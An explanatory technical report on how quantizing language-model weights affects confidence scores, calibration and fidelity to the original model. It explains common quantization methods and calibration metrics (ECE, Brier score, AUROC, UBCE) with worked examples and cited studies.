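# Calibration and confidence shifts in quantized language models

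## Quantization, confidence and calibration

Quantization means storing a language model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits. Makers usually release a model at 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 8 bits roughly halves the memory the model needs, and using 4 bits cuts it to a little over a quarter, so a model built for a data center may fit on one graphics card or a laptop. In this report, "original model" refers to the model at the precision its maker released, and "quantized model" refers to the copy with fewer bits per weight.

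Quantization makes a model's weights coarser, which shifts the scores the model uses to pick its answers. The shift is often too small to change many answers, but it can still change the model's confidence, a score between 0 and 1 attached to the chosen answer. Some systems show an answer only when confidence is high, and otherwise decline to answer, ask a person or send the question to a larger model. Anyone who tuned such a system on the original model needs to know whether a given confidence score from the quantized model still indicates the same chance of a correct answer.

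The question comes up often because 4 bits seem to be the usual choice for people who run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines. The best recent count is in *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, and the internet-scanning firm Censys. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 machines reachable from the internet that ran Ollama, a program for using models locally. Of the number formats they saw, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, turned up on 48% of the machines. The count leaves out machines that weren't exposed to the internet and models run with other programs. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), who scanned for exposed Ollama machines daily for a year, warn against applying such measurements to other serving software.

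A model labelled "4-bit" can average more than 4 bits per weight. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), the Q4_K_M format shrinks Llama-3.1-8B from 15,317 to 4,685 mebibytes, which works out to about 4.9 bits per weight. Some formats keep parts of the network at higher precision. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a 4-bit release with several components at 8 bits.

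### Rounding one group of weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which Khan, L and Misri (2026) apply to groups of 64 weights in *Bits or permutations?*. For 4 bits, the method divides the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, by 7 to get the scale, which is the distance between neighboring levels. It then divides every weight in the group by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The results fit in 4 bits, which can hold whole numbers from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each stored number by the scale to get a usable weight back.

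Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.14. The scale is then 0.02, and four of the 64 weights might fare like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Stored number | Weight the quantized model uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.140 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.053 | 2.65 | 3 | 0.06 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.04 |
| 0.008 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, here 0.01. Small weights change the most relative to their size, and some become zero. In the smaller of the two models that Khan and colleagues tested, about 16% of the weights became exactly zero at 4 bits. The 64 weights share one 16-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit to each, so each weight takes 4.25 bits to store. At 8 bits the divisor is 127 instead of 7, so the steps are about 18 times finer.

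The largest weight alone determines the scale, which is why methods quantize weights in small groups. If the group above also held a weight of 0.7, the scale would be 0.1. Then 0.140 and 0.053 would both become 0.1, and the other two weights in the table would become zero. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) gives 32 to 128 weights as the typical group size.

### The other methods, and the text some of them need

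Four more methods recur in research on quantized models. Two of them, like round-to-nearest, need only the weights. NF4, the 4-bit format of the bitsandbytes library, comes from *QLoRA* (2023). Its 16 levels are spaced according to a bell curve, so they are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Badri and Shaji's *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models* presents HQQ, which uses evenly spaced levels and searches for the scale and offset that best reproduce the original weights. Basta explains that its error measure stops a few extreme weights from dominating the search.

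GPTQ and AWQ also take into account what the weights do to real text. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column and, after each step, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. These adjustments are meant to keep the layer's output close to the original by making the squared difference between WX and ŴX small, where W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ is the rounded one and X is the layer's inputs for some sample text.

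Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed in *AWQ* that a small fraction of the weights, 1% or less, matters far more than the rest, and that these weights can be found by checking which ones multiply the largest inputs. AWQ therefore scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which keeps the product the same while reducing the rounding error. A factor of 2 roughly halves the error on the important weights, but a much larger factor starts to increase the error on the others because it raises the quantization scale shared by the whole group.

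Unlike round-to-nearest, NF4 and HQQ, GPTQ and AWQ need a quantization sample, which is text run through the original model to decide how to round. The sample is usually small and generic. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, for example, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used 128 random sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. The content of the sample can matter. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ may fit its sample too closely and distort the model's behavior on other kinds of text. AWQ uses only the average size of each input from the sample, which in their view makes it less dependent on the choice of text.

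Most papers call the quantization sample "calibration data" or a "calibration set", which is easy to misread because, in the study of confidence, calibration means the match between confidence and accuracy. Running GPTQ on calibration data does not in itself make a model's confidence match its accuracy. The two senses often appear together, as when Proskurina and colleagues quantize with their C4 sample and then report a "calibration error", which concerns confidence. The title *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in the quantization sense.

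### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token that could come next. A function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and it works the same way for a short list of answer options. With K options and scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of option i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)]

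The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, the softmax turns scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 for four options into probabilities of 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. If quantization lowers the first score from 3 to 2 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities become 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The model still picks the same option, but with much less confidence. Lowering all four scores by 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The difference between the top two scores is the model's margin in log-odds, which fell from 2 to 1 in this example.

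Researchers score the answer options in two main ways. Khan and colleagues label the options A to D and read the model's scores for those four letters. Proskurina and colleagues compute the probability of the answer's full text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The two methods can disagree about the same model because a full-text score accumulates the small changes that quantization makes to each token's probability, while a letter score depends on a single token. Longer answers also tend to get lower full-text probabilities.

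### Where a confidence score comes from

The softmax over options is only one source of confidence, and it needs a fixed list of options. When a model writes its own answer, a system has to get the number some other way. The common sources are these:

- The probability of the chosen option, taken directly from the softmax.
- The probability of "yes" when the model checks its own answer. The system shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of "yes" or "True". This method goes by the name P(True), and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) is one of many papers that use it as a baseline.
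- Token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At each step it is the sum of −p log p over the whole vocabulary. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and a split of 0.95 to 0.05 gives 0.20. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, average it over all the tokens of an answer, and then over several sampled answers to the same question.
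- Agreement among repeated samples. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. If eight out of ten mean the same thing, agreement is 0.8. Semantic entropy is a refinement: it groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so that two wordings of one answer do not count as disagreement.
- A number stated in words, as when the model writes that it is 90% sure.

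These confidence measures are not interchangeable. Entropy falls as confidence rises and can exceed 1, so a system must convert it or use it only to rank answers. Quantization may also affect the measures differently. An option's probability responds to even a slight shift in the logits. A stated "90%" is generated text, so if the model always writes its most probable token, the number changes only when the shift is large enough to change a token. With P(True), the quantized model also checks the answer, so quantization may have changed both the answer and the check.

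Confidence also differs from the true-label probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The two are equal when the model answers correctly. If the model assigns 0.7 to a wrong option and chooses it, its confidence is 0.7, but the true-label probability is at most 0.3. Papers sometimes use "confidence" for both.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 and about 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Any test of calibration needs many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

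A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Some papers blur the two concepts. Ayadi and colleagues, for example, describe a well-calibrated model as one whose low uncertainty goes with accurate answers, which is closer to discrimination.

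Abstention means declining to answer. In its simplest form, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and confidences of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.41 on five questions, the system answers the first three and abstains on the other two, an answer rate of 60%. If quantization then raises 0.66 to 0.73, the system answers four questions and the answer rate rises to 80% with the same threshold. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the fourth answer is right. A model can also abstain by outputting a statement that it cannot answer. Yang and colleagues test a version of this with questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. They treat "answerable" and "unanswerable" as two options and compare their probabilities.

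### Why accuracy can miss the change

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top option is correct, so it misses any shift in probabilities that leaves the top option unchanged. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-option question. The original model gives the options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Both models choose the same option, so they score the same on accuracy, but the margin in log-odds grows from 0.04 to 2.94. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would abstain with the original model and answer with the quantized one.

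These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They show that confidence can change a lot while the answer stays the same, but they are not evidence of how often this happens, how large the change usually is, or whether quantization tends to raise or lower confidence.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If quantization turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the total is the same, but ten questions have a new outcome. Detecting either kind of change requires comparing the original and quantized models question by question. This comparison measures fidelity, which is how closely the quantized model reproduces the original model's probabilities and decisions, whether or not they are right.

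Fidelity to the original model and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly with a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, and the quantized model answers the same 80 correctly with a confidence of 0.8 on every answer. Calibration has improved and accuracy is unchanged, but a system that only gives answers with a confidence of at least 0.85 would answer every question using the original model and none using the quantized model.

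## How to measure a change in confidence

Quantization can change calibration, discrimination and fidelity separately, so no single number can measure its effect on confidence. Measuring calibration and discrimination requires questions with known answers. Measuring fidelity requires only the outputs of the original and quantized models, so a team can use unlabelled questions from its own users.

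A small invented example shows how the measures differ. An original model and two quantized copies, X and Y, give the same ten answers to the same ten questions. Seven of the answers are right, so accuracy is 70% for all three models. Only the confidence differs:

| Answers | Of which right | Original's confidence | X's confidence | Y's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First five | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
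| Last five | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence, most often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

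Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The original model is right on four of the five answers it gave at 0.8 and three of the five it gave at 0.6, so its confidence equals its accuracy in both bins and its ECE is 0. Y is 0.1 too confident in both bins, so its ECE is 0.10. X has all its answers in one bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.20.

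ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration in commercial models, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. X scores +0.20 and Y +0.10. This signed gap can be 0 even for a miscalibrated model, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. If another quantized copy swapped the original's scores, giving 0.6 to the first five answers and 0.8 to the last five, its average confidence would still be 0.7 and its signed gap 0, but its ECE would be 0.20.

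The same cancellation can happen inside a bin, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. With two bins split at 0.5 instead of ten bins, all of that swapped copy's answers would land in the upper bin, and its ECE would fall from 0.20 to 0.

Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths:

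ACE = (1 / KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |accuracy(r, k) − confidence(r, k)|

For each answer option, adaptive calibration error (ACE) sorts the questions by the probability the model gave that option and divides them into equal-sized groups. ACE covers the probabilities of all the options, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) covers only that of the chosen one. Proskurina and colleagues use ECE for tasks with two options and ACE for tasks with more, so their calibration errors for the two types of task aren't directly comparable. Other papers use equal-sized groups but include only the chosen answer's probability, and some call that "adaptive" too.

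With equal-count bins, the measured error can depend on how tied answers are assigned. All ten of X's answers have the same confidence, so nothing determines which five go in which bin. The equal-count error is 0.20 if the right answers split four and three between the bins, and 0.30 if they split five and two.

ECE can also be deceptively low for a highly accurate model that gives every answer high confidence, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026).

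### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence_i − outcome_i)²

In the original model, a right answer at 0.8 confidence adds 0.04 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.64. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten terms add up to 2.0, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.20. X scores 0.25 and Y scores 0.21, both slightly worse than the original, since lower scores are better.

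The score combines calibration and discrimination. Nixon and colleagues note that it decomposes into parts, one of which is calibration error. When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the decomposition is simple:

Brier = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The left-hand average is the penalty for miscalibration. The right-hand average is what would remain if confidence were perfectly calibrated, and it shrinks when confidence separates the answers into mostly right and mostly wrong groups. The two parts are 0 and 0.20 for the original, 0.01 and 0.20 for Y, and 0.04 and 0.21 for X. Y's slightly worse score therefore comes entirely from overconfidence, while X's score is also slightly worse because it gives all its answers the same confidence.

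Some papers compute the Brier score over all the options instead of just the chosen one. With two options, this doubles the score, so 0.40 in one paper may equal 0.20 in another.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the ten questions have two options each, p is the confidence when the model is right and 1 minus the confidence when it is wrong. NLL is then 0.59 for the original, 0.76 for X and 0.62 for Y. NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score, where each answer adds at most 1 to the sum before averaging. In NLL, a wrong answer adds 2.3 at 0.9 confidence and 4.6 at 0.99, with no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average.

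### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

The ten answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the original, the right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs (four right answers at 0.8 against two wrong ones at 0.6), and 10 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62. Y raises every score by 0.1, which doesn't change their order, so its AUROC is also 0.62. In X, every pair is a tie, so AUROC falls to 0.50.

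Y is easier to repair than X. Subtracting 0.1 from each of Y's scores would make it as good as the original. Subtracting 0.2 from each of X's scores would also bring its ECE to 0, but all ten answers would have a confidence of 0.7, so AUROC would still be 0.50. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all of a model's scores by one number, can't separate X's answers either.

AUROC has limitations too. It measures only how confidence scores rank the answers, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It also depends on which answers are right. If quantization changes some of the answers, the quantized model makes a different set of errors, and AUROC may change because those errors are easier or harder to detect.

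### Fidelity to the original

Yang and colleagues use five measures of fidelity:

- Agreement is the share of questions on which both models choose the same option.
- Confidence shift is the change in the probability of the chosen option.
- Margin drift is the change in the gap between the top two options.
- Margin correlation indicates whether questions with a large margin in the original still have a relatively large one after quantization.
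- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the full set of option probabilities.

To compute JSD for one question, take the original's probabilities p and the quantized model's probabilities q, and let m be their average, (p + q) / 2. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where the sums run over the options. JSD is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and at most ln 2, about 0.69. With two options per question, going from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a JSD of 0.010, and going from 0.6 to 0.9 gives 0.063. X makes each of these changes on five questions, so its average is 0.037. Y's average is 0.008.

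Here are all the results so far, again for two-option questions. Margins are in probability:

| Measure | Original | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| NLL | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the original | – | 100% | 100% |
| Average confidence shift | – | 0.20 | 0.10 |
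| Average margin drift | – | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average JSD | – | 0.037 | 0.008 |

Agreement is perfect for both copies, but a system that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.75 would show five answers from the original and all ten from X. Agreement is therefore a poor test for anyone who uses the confidence scores. Margin correlation distinguishes the two copies. It is 1 for Y but undefined for X, because all of X's margins are the same.

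A paper should state whether it averages signed changes or their sizes. If confidence rises by 0.1 on half the questions and falls by 0.1 on the other half, the average signed change is zero, but the average size is 0.1.

JSD figures from different papers may also measure different things. Yang and colleagues compare the option probabilities within each question, as above. Proskurina and colleagues use only the true-label probability of each question and sum over the dataset. Their version requires the answer key and misses changes among the wrong options that leave the true-label probability unchanged.

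### The upper-bound calibration error

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, introduced another measure specifically to study quantized language models. Their upper-bound calibration error (UBCE) treats right and wrong answers separately:

UBCE = share wrong × average confidence on wrong answers + share right × (1 − average confidence on right answers)

The original's average confidence is 0.667 on its three wrong answers and 0.714 on its seven right ones, so its UBCE is 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.40. X's UBCE is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and Y's is 0.36. A lower UBCE is supposed to be better, so X ranks first, Y second and the perfectly calibrated original last, which is the reverse of their order under ECE.

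UBCE is the average distance between confidence and the outcome, without the squaring in the Brier score. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its answers and gives them all the same confidence c. Its UBCE is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which falls as c rises, reaching 0.30 at c = 1. Its Brier score is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7, the calibrated value. Making a model more confident lowers UBCE for any group of answers that is more than half right, even if the model is already overconfident.

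UBCE reaches zero only if confidence is 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. Zhong and colleagues describe this as perfect calibration, but it is a much stronger condition, because a model can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence separating every wrong answer from the right ones. The UBCE of a perfectly calibrated model is always twice its Brier score, as with the original model's UBCE of 0.40 and Brier score of 0.20.

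Zhong and colleagues also prove, correctly, that UBCE is never lower than the Brier score or binned ECE, and this holds for all three models here. But an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises, as happens between the original and X. In 5 of the 24 comparisons of real models in their main results, UBCE and the Brier score also moved in opposite directions after quantization. A lower UBCE is therefore not evidence of better calibration. The two averages in it are still useful when reported separately.

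### Comparing the two models fairly

Both models should get the same questions, with the same prompt, the same order of options and the same way of turning scores into confidence. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of quantization and the changed setup. Full-text scoring can itself be done in different ways. Yang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which avoids penalizing longer answers as multiplying the probabilities would.

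When a model states its confidence in words, some answers may lack a valid confidence score. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all answers but calibration only over those with a valid score. That is reasonable for one model, but a quantized model may fail to give valid scores on different questions than the original model does, perhaps the harder ones. A comparison is safer if it uses only the questions where both models gave a valid score and reports how many questions that leaves out.

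Average confidence should be split into right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues write the average as

average confidence = a × (average on right answers) + (1 − a) × (average on wrong answers)

where a is accuracy. Very different pairs of averages can give the same total. In the ten-answer example, the original averages 0.71 on right answers and 0.67 on wrong ones. Y averages 0.81 and 0.77, so both have risen but the gap between them is the same. X averages 0.90 on both.

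When quantization changes which questions a model gets right, the average confidence on right answers covers different questions before and after. A drop in that average might mean that the model became less confident on questions it already got right, or that it now gets some hard questions right with low confidence. Sorting the questions into four groups (right in both models, wrong in both, newly right and newly wrong) separates these explanations.

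### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can change ECE by as much as quantization might. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE in several ways from one set of GPT-5.2's answers and stated confidence scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. With equal-width bins, ECE was 0.082 for 10 bins, 0.095 for 15 and 0.102 for 20. With 10 equal-count bins, it was 0.051. ECE varied this much because the model nearly always stated one of a few round numbers, such as 95 or 100, which left most equal-width bins almost empty.

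More bins show calibration in finer detail, but each bin's accuracy is then estimated from fewer answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins and sets their number to log₂ N + 1, rounded up, with a minimum of five, where N is the sample size. This gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions. The method in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models. Smooth ECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside the binned version.

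No binning method is standard, so expected calibration error (ECE) shouldn't be compared across papers unless the bins match. Researchers comparing two models should use the same method for both and choose it before looking at the results.

Another problem is that small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that gives five answers at 0.8 confidence and five at 0.6 will get four and three right on average, but in any one test it may get five and two, or three and four. ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so the model's average ECE over many such tests would be 0.15, which is higher than Y's. The ten-answer example is therefore useful only for showing the arithmetic. With 500 answers at each confidence level, the average would drop to about 0.016.

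Roelofs and colleagues studied this bias using simulated data modelled on real image classifiers. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width ones, and the bias was worst for well-calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they measured how many answers are needed to detect miscalibration with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

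Studies of quantized models often use much smaller tests. Yang and colleagues' nine benchmarks have between 299 and 1,000 questions each. A difference of one or two points of ECE on one such benchmark, for one model, is weak evidence. Averages over many models and benchmarks are less noisy. Testing both models on the same questions can also detect smaller changes than those simulations suggest, because neither model gets harder questions by chance. But small-sample bias may not cancel when one ECE is subtracted from the other. If the original is well calibrated and the quantized model isn't, the bias inflates the original's ECE more, so the measured difference is too small.

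### Intervals

The most practical way to put an interval on a difference between two models is the bootstrap, which resamples the test questions. Each round draws as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, then computes the measure for both models on those questions and records the difference. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses 1,000 paired draws of this kind for smooth ECE. Scoring both models on the same questions removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Proskurina and colleagues use a paired t-test on confidence for the same reason.

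The bootstrap suits measures that are simple averages over questions, such as the Brier score, agreement and JSD. It is less reliable for ECE. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) tested it on simulated datasets of 100 items, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps. When the true error was small, 90% bootstrap intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time. This is probably because resampling adds noise to an already noisy sample, and noise tends to push ECE up. *Calibration without Ground Truth* warns that a bootstrap interval may not even contain the estimate from the full sample.

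The choice of interval method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Their own method, which corrects for the bias, gave an interval of 0 to 8.3%, so the data were compatible with perfect calibration.

Resampling questions also accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test. With GPTQ or AWQ, a different quantization sample would produce a slightly different quantized model. To find out how much this affects the results, a team has to quantize the model several times with different samples and measure each copy.

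## Why uncertain answers change most

Quantization disturbs the scores behind every answer, but it changes uncertain answers most, largely for arithmetic reasons. If quantization adds a small disturbance to each option's score, a probability of 0.5 moves much further than one of 0.95, and the model's choice changes only if the top two options were already close. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) made this argument for image classifiers, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) made it for language models.

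### How far a disturbance moves a probability

With two options, the softmax gives the first a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m, the first score minus the second, is the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope of the curve is

dp/dm = e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))² = p(1 − p)

If quantization shifts the log-odds by a small amount d, the probability therefore moves by about p(1 − p)d. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.95. The exact results for a shift of 0.4 are close to what the formula gives:

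| Original probability | p(1 − p) | After a shift of +0.4 | After a shift of −0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

With more than two options, the same factor applies when one option's score moves and the others stay put.

### When the answer itself changes

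Yang and colleagues prove a simple condition for a change of answer. Let γ be the original model's margin in log-odds, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts that quantization adds to the scores of the top option and the runner-up. The new margin is γ + δ₁ − δ₂. It is negative exactly when

δ₂ − δ₁ > γ

so the top two options swap only if the difference between their disturbances exceeds the margin. For example, an option at 0.60 against 0.40 has a margin of 0.405. A shift of 0.40 against it leaves it just ahead, at 0.501, and a shift of 0.41 puts it behind.

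When there are more than two options, a third could overtake the top two. Yang and colleagues also show that the answer can't change if every score moves by less than half the margin γ, the gap between the top two scores. The top option starts at least γ ahead of each rival, so it stays ahead if it falls by less than γ/2 and a rival rises by less than γ/2.

If no score moves by more than η, the share of answers that change is at most the share of questions with a margin of 2η or less. With η = 0.2 and two options, only answers with a confidence of about 0.60 or lower could change. This limit helps only if someone has measured η. The result is also why Yang and colleagues favor low-margin questions when they choose a quantization sample.

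A small disturbance can't explain the example in which confidence jumps from 0.51 to 0.95, because that jump requires a shift about seven times as large as the one in the table.

### How noise can produce overconfidence

Suppose a model gives two options 0.50 each and is right half the time on such questions. Quantization then shifts the log-odds by +0.4 or −0.4 with equal chance, regardless of which option is correct. The model picks the first option after a shift of +0.4 and the second after a shift of −0.4, with a confidence of 0.60 in either case.

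Confidence has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 in every case. The probability of the true label is 0.60 in half the cases and 0.40 in the other half, so it still averages 0.50, and the model is still right half the time. The model is now overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Quantization can raise average confidence while lowering accuracy even when the model starts with a slight preference for one answer. Suppose a model chooses between two options with a confidence of 0.55 and is right 55% of the time. A shift of +0.4 in the log-odds of its choice raises confidence to 0.65 and keeps the answer. A shift of −0.4 makes the model switch to the other option with a confidence of 0.55, but that option is right only 45% of the time. If both shifts are equally common, average confidence rises to 0.60 and accuracy falls to 50%.

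When confidence starts at 0.70, a shift of 0.4 is too small to change the answer, so accuracy stays at 70%. Confidence becomes 0.78 or 0.61, which averages 0.69. The average barely changes, but the answers at 0.78 are no more likely to be right than the answers at 0.61. In this model, noise raises average confidence only near ties, and elsewhere it makes the scores less informative.

Some evidence suggests that, near a tie, the disturbance is equally likely to push a choice either way. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied two models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. After 4-bit quantization of weights and layer inputs, 47% of token choices with a margin below 0.1 changed in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected by chance.

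Further from a tie, quantization often shifts margins in a consistent direction. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that the fitted shrinkage predicts how many answers change in 16 models with a median error of 1 point. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that pick an option in a single pass, rounding the weights left margins almost unscaled but lowered them by a constant that depended on the bit width, from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. When a question has several options, noise alone causes part of such a drop, because whichever rival gains the most from it becomes the new runner-up.

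Shrinkage lowers confidence, while noise raises it near ties, so a quantized model could end up more or less confident overall. Shrinking every margin by 10% leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged and has its largest effect at about 0.82, which falls to 0.80. The noise model shows one way quantization can cause overconfidence, but it doesn't predict that quantization always will.

### Ten models on questions about social bias

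Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the largest test of whether uncertain answers change most, in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They made five quantized versions of each of ten instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. One version was 8-bit, made with round-to-nearest. The other four were 4-bit, made with round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, and round-to-nearest after SmoothQuant, which evens out extreme values in a layer's inputs. The 60 models, including the originals, answered about 86,000 questions from 13 datasets on social bias, nine with fixed answer options and four with free-text answers.

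Like Yang and colleagues, Hua and colleagues scored the full text of each fixed option and adjusted for length. They measured uncertainty as the entropy over the options, scaled so that an even split gives 1. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after quantization, by level of entropy. A dash marks a level with almost no answers.

| Dataset | High (above 0.66) | Medium (0.33 to 0.66) | Low (0.33 or less) |
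| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| BiasLens-Choices | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| IAT | 17 | 5 | – |
| CEB-Recognition | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| StereoSet | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Adult | 6 | 0 | – |
| SocialStigmaQA | – | – | 0 |

In every dataset with more than one uncertainty level, the most uncertain answers changed most. Hua and colleagues report that uncertain answers changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. That range matches BBQ (21% of uncertain answers changed, against 6% of confident ones) and StereoSet (11% against 1%), the only two datasets where the rate for confident answers doesn't round to zero. In SocialStigmaQA, the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and under 1% of answers changed.

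Entropy is an imperfect substitute for the margin. In BBQ, for example, the questions describe two people without enough information to choose between them, and a third option is that the answer can't be determined. The models gave that option almost no probability. An even split between the other two has a normalized entropy of ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63, so a perfect tie falls in Hua and colleagues' medium-uncertainty band. That band held 70% of BBQ's answers and, by the table's figures, about three-fifths of the changes.

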